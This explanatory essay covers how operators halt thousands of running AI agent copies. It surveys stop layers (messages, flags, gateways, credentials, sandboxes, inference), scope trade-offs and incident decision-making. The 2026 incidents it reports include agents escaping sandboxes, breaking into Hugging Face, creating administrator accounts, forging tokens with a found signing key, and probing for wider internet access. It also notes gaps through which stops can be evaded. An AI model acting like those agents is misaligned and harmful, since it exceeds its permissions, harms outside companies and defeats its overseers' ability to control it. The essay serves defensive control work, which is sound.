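# Stopping Thousands of Running Copies of an AI Agent

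## What a deployed copy is and what it means to stop one

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task. It can run commands, edit files and send requests to other companies' services as well as write text. A copy is one running instance of a model working on one task, and many copies can run at once. A company that sells a coding agent may have thousands running, and a laboratory may start tens of thousands for a single round of tests. All copies of a model share the same weights, the file of learned numbers that define the model, but each has its own instructions, history, tools and passwords, and may have started its own helpers.

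A copy of an agent has parts that run on several machines, often under different owners, and some of them may restart by themselves after a failure. This makes it harder to stop than an ordinary program, where the operating system ends one process and clears whatever the program held in memory. An order to stop a copy can therefore refer to quite different actions, and an operator who carries out one of them may leave most of the copy in place.

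In July 2026, OpenAI had to stop a large number of running agents. It was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use flaws in software, on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, with some of its usual safeguards off. Agents escaped their isolated environment, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, staff connected it with Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Three outside investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated the scale. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning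 and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, that roughly 1,200 of them communicated over an improvised message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. These figures are estimates because the investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. They did not examine OpenAI's response, so the account of how the agents were stopped comes from OpenAI.

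### How a copy runs

The weights sit in the memory of inference servers, computers with specialised chips that take in text and produce the model's continuation. A popular model runs on many of these servers. Anthropic serves its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and InfoQ (2025) reports that when three bugs overlapped in August and September 2025, each produced different symptoms on different platforms, at different rates. Even in the worst hour, a routing error affected only 16% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. So a model's name refers to a pool of servers, each handling requests from many unrelated copies.

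The harness is the program around the model that sends it text, runs the tools it asks for and returns the results. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the steps for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to an inference server. The model's output is either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder.
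3. If it is a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the whole, now longer, text back to the server.
4. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call.

An agent can make hundreds of tool calls before that last step. The programmer Simon Willison notes that most coding agents have a dozen or more tools, the most powerful of which execute code.

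Codex sends the entire conversation with every request. OpenAI's interface has an option to store the earlier part on the server, but Codex leaves it off, mainly to keep each request "fully stateless" and to serve customers who do not want OpenAI to store their data. The server may cache some computation to reduce the work for the next request, but if the cache disappears, the server can recompute it from the text.

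While a tool runs, or while the harness waits for a person to approve a command, no inference server is working on the copy. The copy is then just a saved text and a program that can send it. If an operator switched off every server holding the weights at that moment, the copy would lose nothing, and it would continue from the same line once the servers came back.

Anthropic has taken the separation further in Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for its customers. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that put everything into one container (a packaged environment for running programs), so the session was lost if the container failed. The present design has three parts. The session is a log of everything that has happened, and the system only adds to it. The harness runs the loop. The sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent's commands run. If the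 sandbox fails, the harness reports the failure to the model as a tool error, and the model can request a new sandbox. If the harness fails, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, a whole run can be rebuilt from its session at any point.

The newer design is clearly more reliable, but it makes a copy harder to stop. In the older design, killing the container killed the copy, whereas the newer one treats a dead container or harness like any other fault and tries to recover. Anthropic's *Session operations* explains that a session in this condition has the status "rescheduling", which means that an error has occurred and the system is retrying automatically. To end such a copy, an operator has to deal with the log as well as the processes.

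### One tool call, and where it can be halted

Suppose a copy running on a service like this has found a bug and is about to file a ticket in another company's issue tracker. The harness sends the conversation to an inference server, where the provider can refuse the request. The provider can also cut the output off partway, because the model produces it a piece at a time.

If the whole output arrives, it is still only text containing the name of a tool and what to put in the ticket. Nothing has changed in the outside world, and the harness can still drop the call or hold it until a person approves it.

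Otherwise the call goes to a proxy, a go-between that holds a token identifying the session. The proxy can refuse the session. If it doesn't, it fetches the issue tracker's password from a vault, a separate store that neither the harness nor the sandbox can read. An operator can stop the call at this step by emptying the vault beforehand. If the proxy gets the password, it sends the request over the network. A network rule can still block the request, and the tracker's owner can reject it by cancelling the password or suspending the account.

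After that the tracker creates the ticket. For a short time the call is an in-flight action, meaning it has left the operator's systems and nobody there knows the outcome yet. Halting the copy now prevents the harness from adding the result to the log and querying the model again, but it does not undo the ticket.

Some calls do not go through the proxy. When a Managed Agents session works on a code repository, the service puts the repository's access token in the sandbox's Git settings at the start, so the agent can upload code from inside the sandbox. Shutting the proxy would not stop these uploads. An operator would have to cut the sandbox's network or cancel the token at the repository's host. In Codex, Bolin writes, the sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool, and third-party tools have to enforce their own limits. The copy could therefore still reach those tools after an operator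 destroyed the sandbox.

### Five operations

People use "shut it down" for at least five different things.

| Operation | What the operator does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing new work | Rejects new tasks, or rejects new requests to the model | If only new tasks: every copy already at work. If all requests: harnesses, sandboxes, saved text and any tool still running |
| Pausing | Holds a copy between steps and keeps its text so that it can resume | The sandbox, the passwords and any job the copy has set going elsewhere |
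| Killing | Ends the copy's processes and prevents anything from restarting them | The weights, all other copies, and whatever the copy changed outside itself |
| Rolling back the version | Replaces the model with an earlier version | The harnesses, with their text and passwords, now driven by a different model; sometimes also copies still on the withdrawn version |
| Locking away the weights | Moves the weight files to restricted storage and removes them elsewhere | Servers that have already loaded the weights, and models derived from them |

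The distinction within the first row matters a good deal in practice. During the July incident, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from starting, but stopping runs already in progress was a separate step. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic refused requests as well as tasks when a US government export-control directive led it to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that its other models were unaffected. Refusing requests prevents copies that are already running from continuing, since each needs the model again at its next step.

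Customers saw the stop as an error message. Willison (2026) had a script greeting Fable 5 about once a minute that evening. One attempt got a cheerful reply, and the next got a notice that the model was unavailable and that he should use Opus 4.8 instead. A harness that receives such a notice still has its whole conversation and can send it to another model. Notion, the note-taking company, made a similar switch for its customers. Its *Incident #4596* (2026) announced that custom agents set to Fable 5 would use Opus 4.8, so those agents continued the same work with a different model. A provider can also easily reverse a refusal. On June 30, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls and that Anthropic would begin restoring access the next day (notice reposted in Willison, 2026).

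Pausing a copy is harder to define than stopping one. In Managed Agents, an operator sends an interrupt and waits for the session to become idle. But the interrupt does not end any "workflow run" that the agent started, and a session can be idle while such a run is still open. Anthropic advises either sending the agent a message that asks it to stop its runs or waiting for them to finish. Asking works only if the agent complies, so it is unreliable when the operator is pausing the agent for misbehaviour. A spending cap can also pause a session, with the risk that raising or removing the cap automatically resumes the work.

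An operator of the same service has to interrupt a running session before archiving or deleting it. Archiving blocks new events and keeps the history. Deleting destroys the sandbox, the files the session produced and the log of what the copy did, but it leaves the memory stores and the vaults holding the passwords the copy was using, because these are separate resources. Stopping processes can also leave access in place on a laboratory's own systems. In July OpenAI terminated six pods (groups of containers on a computing cluster) that its models had created, and it had to separately remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had also created.

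Whether a rollback affects copies that are already running depends on the harness. Codex can switch models in the middle of a conversation, though it loses its cached computation. A Managed Agents session keeps the model it started with until it ends. According to Anthropic's *Start a session*, new sessions use the latest version of the agent's settings by default, so an operator who changes the model there corrects only the sessions started afterwards. Even when a running session can switch models, the replacement continues the withdrawn model's conversation, including its plans and half-finished work.

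Locking away the weights keeps anyone from starting the model again. It is the most drastic of the five and, taken alone, possibly the slowest to take effect, because a server loads the weights into memory when it starts and doesn't use the file after that. Shutting down inference stops the copies that are already running. OpenAI moved the research model's saved versions into restricted storage, removed the accessible copies from the places researchers had kept them, and began changing the encryption keys. It also stopped all training and inference for that model and the models derived from it.

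### Who holds which part

Where a copy runs determines which of these operations the developer can carry out. Inside the laboratory, the developer owns the inference servers, the harness and the sandbox, so it can carry out all five. However, the July incident shows that a developer can own every part of the system and still not know what is running on it.

Products differ in who runs the agent and where. In Managed Agents, the developer normally runs the whole system. Codex CLI runs on the user's own machine, and only the model calls go to OpenAI. Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* describes how Claude Code, its coding agent, can keep sessions running in the background with no terminal window attached, so closing the window does not stop the copy.

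Customers who use a model through an API (an interface for other programs) write or choose their own harness and store the conversation and passwords themselves. The developer can refuse their requests but cannot end a process or cancel a tool call on their systems. The refusal also applies only to the developer's own servers. Codex users, for instance, can change a setting to send requests to any compatible provider.

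When cloud companies resell models, who operates the inference servers depends on the service. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs the servers, and model developers have no access to the accounts that hold their models, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. On Claude Platform on AWS, customers sign in and pay through AWS, but Anthropic operates the service, according to AWS. Anthropic also operates the inference for Claude on Microsoft's Foundry service, although Microsoft says the processing takes place in its Azure cloud. A developer that wants to withdraw a model can therefore act directly on the last two services, but on Bedrock it needs Amazon to act.

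When a model's weights are openly released, anyone who has downloaded the file and has suitable chips can run the inference server, the harness and the sandbox without contacting the developer. The developer can take the file off its own site and shut down the copies it hosts. All five operations are still possible on the other copies, but only the person running those copies can carry them out.

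## The points at which a stop can be applied

An operator can stop running copies at six layers, from the conversation down to the chips that compute the model's output. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that no single off switch exists, so AI companies are experimenting with several layers of defence. The layers differ in who controls them and how narrowly they can target copies. A stop applied close to a copy can usually halt it without affecting others, but it relies on the harness, or even the agent itself, doing what the operator expects. A stop applied further down works regardless of what the agent does, but it tends to halt many copies that were doing their assigned work properly.

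| Layer | Who can use it | Must the agent cooperate? | What stops at once | What continues | Innocent work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message asking the agent to stop | Anyone who can write to the session: user, orchestrator, operator | Yes | Nothing, until the agent reads the message and complies | Everything until then, and background jobs the agent forgets to end | Very little, since the agent can save its work first |
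| Flag read by the harness or job scheduler | Whoever runs the harness or scheduler | No, but the harness or scheduler has to be intact | The copy's next step, or the start of new jobs | A tool call already running, jobs set going elsewhere | Waiting time for every copy the flag covers |
| Refusal at the model gateway | The model provider, or a company that routes its agents' requests through its own gateway | No | The copy's next request to the model | Running tools, the sandbox, any other model the harness can reach | Waiting time for every copy behind the same key, identity or model name |
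| Revoked credential or blocked tool gateway | The administrator of the identity system or gateway, or the owner of the tool | No | New calls to the tools concerned | The model's reasoning, commands in the sandbox, tools with other credentials | Tool work of every copy that shares the credential |
| Network cut or killed sandbox | Whoever runs the machines | No | Traffic to and from the sandbox, or every command in it | After a cut, local commands. After a kill, the harness, which may request a new sandbox | After a cut, tasks that need the network. After a kill, unsaved files as well |
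| Inference shut down, weights locked away | Whoever runs the inference servers and holds the files | No | Every request to that model | Sandboxes, running tools, harnesses that switch to another model | All work on that model, including customers' work |

### Messages and flags

A message is the mildest stop. The harness adds it to the conversation and the model reads it at its next step, so a copy that is waiting for an hour-long command may not see it for an hour. The agent knows what it is in the middle of, so it can finish writing a file, tell its helpers to stop and leave a note on how far it got, which none of the lower layers can do. But a message works only if the agent complies and the model is still running, so operators have to send it before they shut down inference.

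A flag is a value in a shared store, such as "paused", that the harness checks before each step. Because the harness reads the flag instead of the model, the stop does not depend on the model's compliance. A job scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, can use a flag in the same way to refuse new jobs or end those in progress.

The operator also has to decide what happens to a step that has already begun. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, distinguishes a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish, from a hard stop, which cuts it off. A flag that the harness checks between steps gives a soft stop. A hard stop also requires ending the running tool, which can leave an action unfinished.

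A flag can stop a copy only if the code that reads the flag still controls that copy. A background job that the agent started earlier does not check the flag. An operator also cannot trust the harness or the scheduler on a machine that the agents control. In July 2026, agents gained administrator rights over a cluster in OpenAI's research environment. OpenAI wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster.

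OpenAI's block on ExploitGym was a stop at this layer. But much of the response was finding and dismantling individual pieces, including 311 repositories that agents had used to pass messages.

OpenAI is developing company-wide tooling that would find and halt evaluations by type of workload, type of agent or evaluation task. OpenAI says it is meant to let responders stop evaluations "quickly and conclusively". With it, a responder could halt every run of one evaluation without listing the machines, or every agent of one type across several evaluations. The tooling was unfinished when OpenAI published its technical report, which gives no results from using it. It also depends on jobs being labelled accurately. If a researcher launches a run by hand and leaves out the evaluation's name, an order to halt that evaluation will probably miss the run.

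### Refusal at the model gateway

A model gateway sits between the harness and the inference servers and checks each request before passing it on. The model provider has one, and a company that uses other firms' models can set up its own so that its agents' requests pass through a point it controls.

MuleSoft sells a control for such gateways called Agent Kill Switch. According to MuleSoft, it is generally available and lets an operator stop a single request, a session, one agent instance or an entire tenant (a customer account). The company argues that on most platforms an operator can stop a faulty agent only by shutting down the runtime, the shared program in which the agents run, which also takes every healthy agent offline. Axios quotes the company as saying, "The kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it." MuleSoft also claims that a stopped agent cannot get through any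 model proxy (the gateway's entry point to a model) in the system, that neighbouring agents will refuse its requests, and that one "Restore" returns it to exactly the state it was in.

The product's documentation describes a more limited feature than the launch announcement does. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* says that the feature works only on gateways that customers run themselves. An administrator has to apply the kill-switch policy to each model proxy separately, and the block covers only the proxies that have it. The gateway identifies an agent by an identifier in its access token and checks for an exact match in a list of blocked agents. A companion policy flags suspicious behaviour, but a person has to review the flag before anything is quarantined. If the administrator has added no detection rules, this policy forwards every request and flags nothing.

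The vendor's claim about evasion is therefore plausible for traffic through the protected proxies, as long as the agent cannot get a token with a different identifier. An agent that can reach a model by another route can still evade the stop. The promise of a clean restore should be read as covering only the agent's access, because letting an agent back in does not undo the emails it has sent or the records it has changed.

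### Credentials and tool gateways

An operator can leave the model running and cut off its access to tools. MintMCP sells a gateway for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. MintMCP's *Operational controls* describes a single switch that rejects every tool call an organisation's people and agents make through the gateway. Existing sessions fail at their next request. The administrators' pages and the audit log keep working, so staff can investigate while tool calls are blocked and then turn traffic back on. Only administrators with a particular permission can use the switch.

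The same product has narrower controls. An administrator can disable one tool, restrict who may use one set of tools, replace one shared token, or suspend one user through the company's identity system, which also ends that user's active sessions. MintMCP advises deleting a set of tools only as a last resort, because someone then has to recreate it. Most client programs reconnect automatically, according to MintMCP, so a misbehaving copy that is still running could carry on when an administrator restores traffic with the main switch.

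Okta, which sells identity and login systems, tells administrators to cancel an agent's access at its source by disabling the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that issues its authorisations. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, but those it already has remain valid until they expire unless an administrator revokes them too. Okta calls this procedure a kill switch, but administrators must carry it out manually, and suspicious behaviour does not trigger it.

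The enterprise workflow software company ServiceNow combines this layer with the previous one. At its conference in May 2026, it demonstrated a kill switch on a pricing agent that had received hidden instructions to set shipping to $1 and not log the change. The Letter Two (2026) reports that the software mapped which systems were at risk, and the switch then disabled the agent's access to models and tools through ServiceNow's AI Gateway. Fortune (2026) reports that the switch revoked the agent's permissions, traced what it had done in every system it had touched and opened a top-priority security incident. The attack was simulated, so the demonstration shows the design but gives little evidence of how the switch performs on a large fleet. ServiceNow had not yet released the switch to customers. Its existing product let administrators cancel a running workflow or end the underlying job, and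 separately deactivate the trigger that would restart the agent.

A copy that loses its tools keeps running, gets errors where it expected results, and may now have an impossible task, a side effect that vendors' descriptions tend to omit. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic observed that models with impossible tasks pursue unwanted and sometimes misaligned strategies to complete them. That observation came from evaluations and internal use, where nobody had used a kill switch, but it suggests that an operator who blocks a misbehaving copy's tools should refuse its model requests at the same time.

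### Why a shared credential is a bad unit

Many workloads in OpenAI's research environment used the same credential for Artifactory, a server from which agents could install software packages. On July 5, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI found that agents had compromised this server. OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the next day, it had removed the shared credential from new research workloads. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

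Revoking a shared credential for installing packages stops installation for every copy that uses it, including copies on unrelated tasks, but leaving it in place lets the misbehaving copies continue. Because all the copies use the same login name, an investigator can't tell from the credential alone which copy made a request. The operator may therefore have to decide whether to revoke it before knowing which copies are responsible.

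Revoking a credential can also stop too little, because agents can hold credentials that their operator never issued. In July one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them where other agents could pick them up. Cancelling that agent's own login would have left all 14 working. Later that month, agents running on a different internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves new administrator tokens. Revoking such tokens one at a time achieves very little until the operator replaces the key.

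The usual remedy is to give each copy its own short-lived credential that identifies the copy and its task. MuleSoft asks customers to do part of this by registering each agent under a unique name and including the identifiers of the agent and the person it acts for in the agent's token. But a company could still register one "research agent" and run 5,000 copies under that name. The gateway would then treat them as a single agent, and blocking that agent would block every copy.

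### Network and sandbox

Cutting the network prevents a copy from reaching anything new and leaves its sandbox intact for investigators. If the harness runs inside the sandbox, a complete cut also separates the copy from its model. If the harness runs outside, as in Anthropic's Managed Agents, the model can keep issuing commands, and those that don't need a connection still run. Killing the sandbox stops those commands too, but destroys any files that haven't been saved elsewhere.

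On July 20, OpenAI initially blocked outbound access for all workloads in the research environment. It also blocked access to Artifactory, which it later removed from the environment, and deleted private links to a service that fetched web content. OpenAI could take these measures without knowing which copies were misbehaving, but they would also have interrupted any research job in that environment that needed a web page or a software package, whichever model it ran on.

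In October 2026, Anthropic suspended internet access for all its internal evaluations as a precaution. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got round restrictions. Anthropic suspended access even though it considered the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It had already done this for some of the riskiest cybersecurity evaluations, Europa Press reports, and it extended the measure until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring could stop such behaviour.

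This stop removes an ability but leaves the copies running. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, describes Anthropic's measure as a cut to live web access. An evaluation made up of mathematics problems can proceed as before, but one that tests how well a model uses websites has to wait or run without live websites. Stored pages may be enough for some tests. OpenAI's new rules for high-risk research similarly forbid direct internet access but allow a cached service for specific workflows. Anthropic's approach is attractive mainly because nobody has to predict which model or task will cause trouble next. However, it covers only evaluations, while the October report also deals with Anthropic's everyday internal use of Claude.

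### Inference and weights

Shutting down inference for a model halts every copy of it at its next step, wherever the harness is running, if the operator controls all the inference servers. The disruption therefore depends on who uses the model. The research model behind most of the July attack was available to only a small number of OpenAI staff, so OpenAI could stop all inference for it without cutting off any customers.

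GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, was a commercial product. OpenAI kept it running and relied on blocking the evaluation. The company reports that the incident did not affect the availability of its products.

One proposal would add a stop at the chip. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested AI chips that run only with a valid authorisation. Withholding the authorisation would cut off the computing power an AI system needs. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, though the think tank believes they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get round them. A stop at this level would presumably be blunt, since a chip without authorisation can't run harmless models either.

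### Choosing the scope

The scope of a stop order is the set of copies it covers. Each layer can select copies only by the information available to it. At the harness, this is the session and usually the task; at a model gateway, a key, a model name and perhaps an agent's identifier; at a firewall, machines and addresses; and at an inference server, the model being run. None of this information shows directly whether a copy is misbehaving, so the operator has to choose an available property that the misbehaving copies share and accept that the order will also cover other copies with that property.

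The smallest useful scope for a stop is a single action. OpenAI's Codex has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model examines tool calls that need extra permissions and can block a call or ask the user about it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs it tested. The next scope up is a session, which suits a problem confined to one copy, such as a malicious instruction on a web page it read.

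If many sessions fail in the same way, the task may be the cause, and then a stop by task type makes more sense. On July 23, 2026, for example, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations, found some in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. The incidents turned out to involve three models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model), so withdrawing any one would have left the other two running in the same kind of test.

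A stop can be applied to a single customer when a key is stolen or an account is abusive. MintMCP's main switch and MuleSoft's tenant-wide stop both work at this level. Everyone in the customer's organisation then loses the use of the agent, including staff who had nothing to do with the problem.

A stop by model version makes sense when the fault is in the model or when nobody can identify a smaller group to stop. It can affect many more users than the original target. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all customers after the government ordered it to restrict use by foreign nationals, according to B2B News' *Anthropic suspends AI models after US security warning* (2026). Requests to a model do not normally include the user's nationality, so Anthropic probably had no quick way to apply the order to foreign nationals alone.

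The widest stop covers all models, tasks and customers. It requires the least knowledge of the problem, which is its main advantage in the first minutes of an incident, but it also halts any agents helping with the investigation.

### An example with 5,000 copies

Suppose an operator is running 5,000 copies of one model, and 40 of them are misbehaving. All 40 are among the 300 copies working on one type of task. Those 300 are among 2,000 copies that share a credential for a package server. The operator expects the investigation to take two hours, and can set a flag on the task type, revoke the shared credential or shut down inference for the model. The figures are invented, but the proportions aren't unusual for a fleet with mixed work.

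| Stop | Copies affected | Effect on the 40 | Innocent copies affected | Innocent copy-hours lost in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler flag on the task type | 300 | All pause after the current step | 260 | 520 |
| Revoking the shared credential | 2,000 | All lose the package server, none stops running | 1,960 | Up to 3,920 |
| Shutting down inference | 5,000 | All halt at their next request | 4,960 | 9,920 |

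For every misbehaving copy, the flag interrupts 6.5 innocent ones, revoking the credential interrupts 49, and shutting down inference interrupts 124. Revoking the credential is clearly the worst choice in this case. It affects far more copies than the flag and does not halt any of the 40 misbehaving copies, which can still think, run commands in their sandboxes and use their other tools. The figure of 3,920 copy-hours (a copy-hour is one hour of one copy's work) is an upper bound because some innocent copies will not need a new package during those two hours.

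The flag looks best as long as the labels are right. If 5 of the 40 copies carry the wrong task label, the flag pauses only 35 and the other 5 keep running. Shutting down inference would catch those 5 but lose another 9,400 copy-hours, or 1,880 for each one. That loss is far too large if they are only wasting computing time, but probably worth accepting if they are breaking into another company's systems.

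The operator could also stop individual sessions. If monitoring has found the sessions for 30 of the 40 copies that need to be stopped, stopping those sessions loses no work by other copies but leaves 10 running. If tasks are labeled correctly, the flag on the task type also stops those 10, but it loses 520 copy-hours of other copies' work, or 52 for each of the 10.

These figures apply only if the copies pause and resume where they left off. If the operator instead kills the sandboxes of the 300 copies, and the innocent copies have an average of 1.5 hours of unsaved work each, the loss rises from 520 copy-hours to 910.

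## Deciding to stop, and who decides

The operator in the last example already knew that 40 of the 5,000 copies were misbehaving. In a real incident, the person on duty usually starts with an alert that may be false, and may not know what the copies are for. Someone then has to judge how serious the alert is, reach the people who can act on it, and decide whether to stop the copies. In September 2026, OpenAI took two and a half hours to complete these steps while the agent kept running.

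### From alert to order

At OpenAI, the first alert usually comes from another AI model that reviews what the agents have done. In March 2026, AINews described a system that gave every interaction a severity level within 30 minutes of its ending. If the system found a possible anomaly, it alerted two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation. An alert that arrives after a session has ended can't stop that session, but it may lead staff to stop others like it. OpenAI planned to shorten this delay until the monitor could block actions as they happened.

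The severity level determines how many alerts people have to read. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that the GPT-5.4 monitor analysed tens of millions of sessions by OpenAI's internal coding agents in its first five months. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, which requires human review, and many of those came from deliberate tests. That is roughly seven a day, few enough for a small team to read with care. None reached the highest level, so nobody at OpenAI had yet handled a top-level alert from this monitor.

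OpenAI extended the monitoring after the July attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, small detectors now check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing power, to examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI says the monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

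According to the same document, if the monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a highest-priority alert that pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the run to continue, so an inconclusive investigation ends in a pause. But OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting concerning activity, so an hour can pass before anyone has to order a pause, and the order then takes time to reach the copies.

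The August rule also depends on people answering the page. OpenAI addressed this in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines it published on September 28. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the guidelines set a time limit for acknowledging a priority alert, and that the training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges it in time. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice at the time.

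Customers who build agents on OpenAI's models have to make their own arrangements. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* says they can route safety alerts to a system their own team operates, and advises them to have the person responsible for the task compare the agent's actions with the intended work. When OpenAI has paused a chat as a precaution, its help page tells users to leave the task stopped if they cannot determine whether continuing is appropriate, which is much the same default as the August rule.

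### Who may give the order

Companies that run large cloud services usually put one person, the incident commander, in charge of a serious outage. They borrowed the role from the emergency services. The commander decides what to do next and assigns and tracks the work, while others search the logs and repair the machines. The job goes to a trained person on the duty rota, whatever their usual rank, and they keep it until they explicitly hand it over.

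The company has to decide who can order a stop before an incident happens, because stopping disrupts work, often that of colleagues. Suppose an engineer on night duty gets an alert about a training run that another team has spent weeks preparing. Without clear authority, the engineer will probably look for someone senior, who will want to know more before deciding, and the run will continue while they talk. An engineer who already has permission to pause the run, and knows that nobody will hold a false alarm against them, can act on the evidence available.

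Agent fleets make the problem harder because knowledge and incentives are split between teams. The research team knows what the run is supposed to do, but it loses the most if the run is stopped. The security team can recognise an intrusion but may not know whether the run includes a planned attack exercise. OpenAI's August rule requires paging both teams and the safety team, and it gives all three the duty to pause, but it doesn't name one person to decide if they disagree.

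One solution is to make stopping easier than continuing. The essay *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities for treating decisions to halt and to proceed the same way. It proposes that a risky step should need approval from all four groups involved in the decision, and that any of them should be able to halt work immediately in an emergency. This is compatible with having an incident commander, since many people can have the right to order a pause while the commander decides whether to widen, keep or lift it.

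OpenAI's September guidelines give this kind of veto to senior leaders. Before a major reinforcement-learning run (training that rewards a model for successful results) starts or continues, the team has to write a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable. According to 卜, another team member then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. The reviewers include the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

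A veto of this kind is too slow for an alert at night, but the guidelines also require a plan for immediately pausing all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case. Under the guidelines, the senior leader in charge of a run is accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews. That should give leaders less reason to let a doubtful run continue, although it might also make some of them reluctant to call something an incident.

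### The run of September 20, 2026

On Sunday, September 20, OpenAI was training an internal research model on search tasks. One agent had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. It was supposed to work offline with a stored copy of the web, but it reached the live internet and began querying a public chatbot. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAI stoppt erneut* that the agent first sent the chatbot a test question about the capital of France and then 18 more questions, four of them about ways to widen its access.

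Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes of the agent's escape, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The run should have stopped automatically at this point, but it did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. The agent therefore ran for somewhat under three hours after it escaped, and at most 18 minutes of that went to detecting the problem and reaching a person.

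Cornelißen gives two causes for the delay: the automatic stop failed, and people inside OpenAI were unsure whether to stop the run. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report that the run was "manually stopped two and a half hours later when this was resolved". The second cause is more revealing because OpenAI had already reached a person who could look at the alert, but for most of that time it had not decided whether to stop the run.

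OpenAI had published its 30-minute rule a month earlier, but this pause came more than 30 minutes after the alert. If the alert had the highest priority, staff took about five times as long as the rule allows. If it had a lower priority, the monitor gave too low a priority to an agent that had crossed from a closed environment to the internet.

The automatic pause in the September 28 guidelines, at least as 卜 describes it, would not have helped either. It takes effect when nobody acknowledges an alert in time, and on September 20 somebody acknowledged the alert in three minutes. An acknowledgement shows only that someone has seen the alert. To prevent a repeat, the pause would have to take effect unless someone records a decision in time.

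The monitor also misjudged severity. A later review found further attempts to get out by the same route that the monitor had rated too low. The system logged the traffic from the affected environment, but a detector for unusual traffic exempted that environment. Cornelißen adds that the monitor treated some failed attempts as harmless, and objects that an agent that fails ten times to get past a barrier is testing it. This seems right, because a failed attempt is good evidence of what the agent will do next, even though it does no damage.

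### The wider pause

After stopping one run, OpenAI still had to decide what to do about the others. Its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI wrote in its report that it had "subsequently decided to pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The other runs had not necessarily done anything wrong, but the incident cast doubt on an assumption behind the safety case.

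The public statements differed on the scope of the pause. According to the report, OpenAI paused inference with tools, "defined broadly", but OpenAI's Micah Carroll wrote on X that all inference for the most capable models remained stopped (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The difference matters to anyone who has to carry out such an order, because a top model that only answers questions would be stopped under Carroll's description but not under the report's. OpenAI mentioned no effect on ChatGPT, Codex or the API.

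The dates are also slightly uncertain. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, places the decision on Friday, September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing other incidents from the summer. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1 after 11 days, counting from the original incident. If the wider pause began on September 25, it lasted six days, and OpenAI took five days to extend the stop from one run to the rest.

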